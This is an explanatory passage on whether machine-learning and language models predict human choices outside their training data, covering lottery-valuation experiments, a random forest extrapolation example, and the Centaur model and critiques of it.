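Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They used experiments in which people said what guaranteed amount of money they would accept in place of a lottery. Machine-learning algorithms predicted the answers better than standard economic models of risk when trained and tested on data from the same experiment, but the economic models were more reliable when trained on some experiments and tested on others.

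An example shows why this can happen. Suppose people value a 50% chance of winning $100 at $35. A common economic model assumes that multiplying the prize by ten multiplies this value by ten, so it predicts $350 for a 50% chance of winning $1,000. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the answers given in similar cases, so it cannot predict more than the highest answer in its training data. If no prize in that data exceeded $100, its prediction for the $1,000 lottery will be far too low. The economic model predicts better only if its assumption about larger prizes is roughly right.

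Language models can draw on much more varied data. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained one called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They report in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) that it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also did well when they changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option task, or tested it on a new kind of problem.

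Centaur usually predicts a person's next choice given that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. This is much easier than forecasting behavior under a policy that nobody has experienced. If someone has chosen the left option nine times in a row, predicting left again requires no understanding of why. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur relies on such patterns by replacing the original instructions with an order to always choose one particular option. Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the choices and too little on the task.

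Another critique, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), found that when Centaur produced whole sequences of choices on its own, its behavior differed systematically from people's. A government using such a model to forecast a reform would face the same problem, because it would have no earlier choices under the new rules to give the model.
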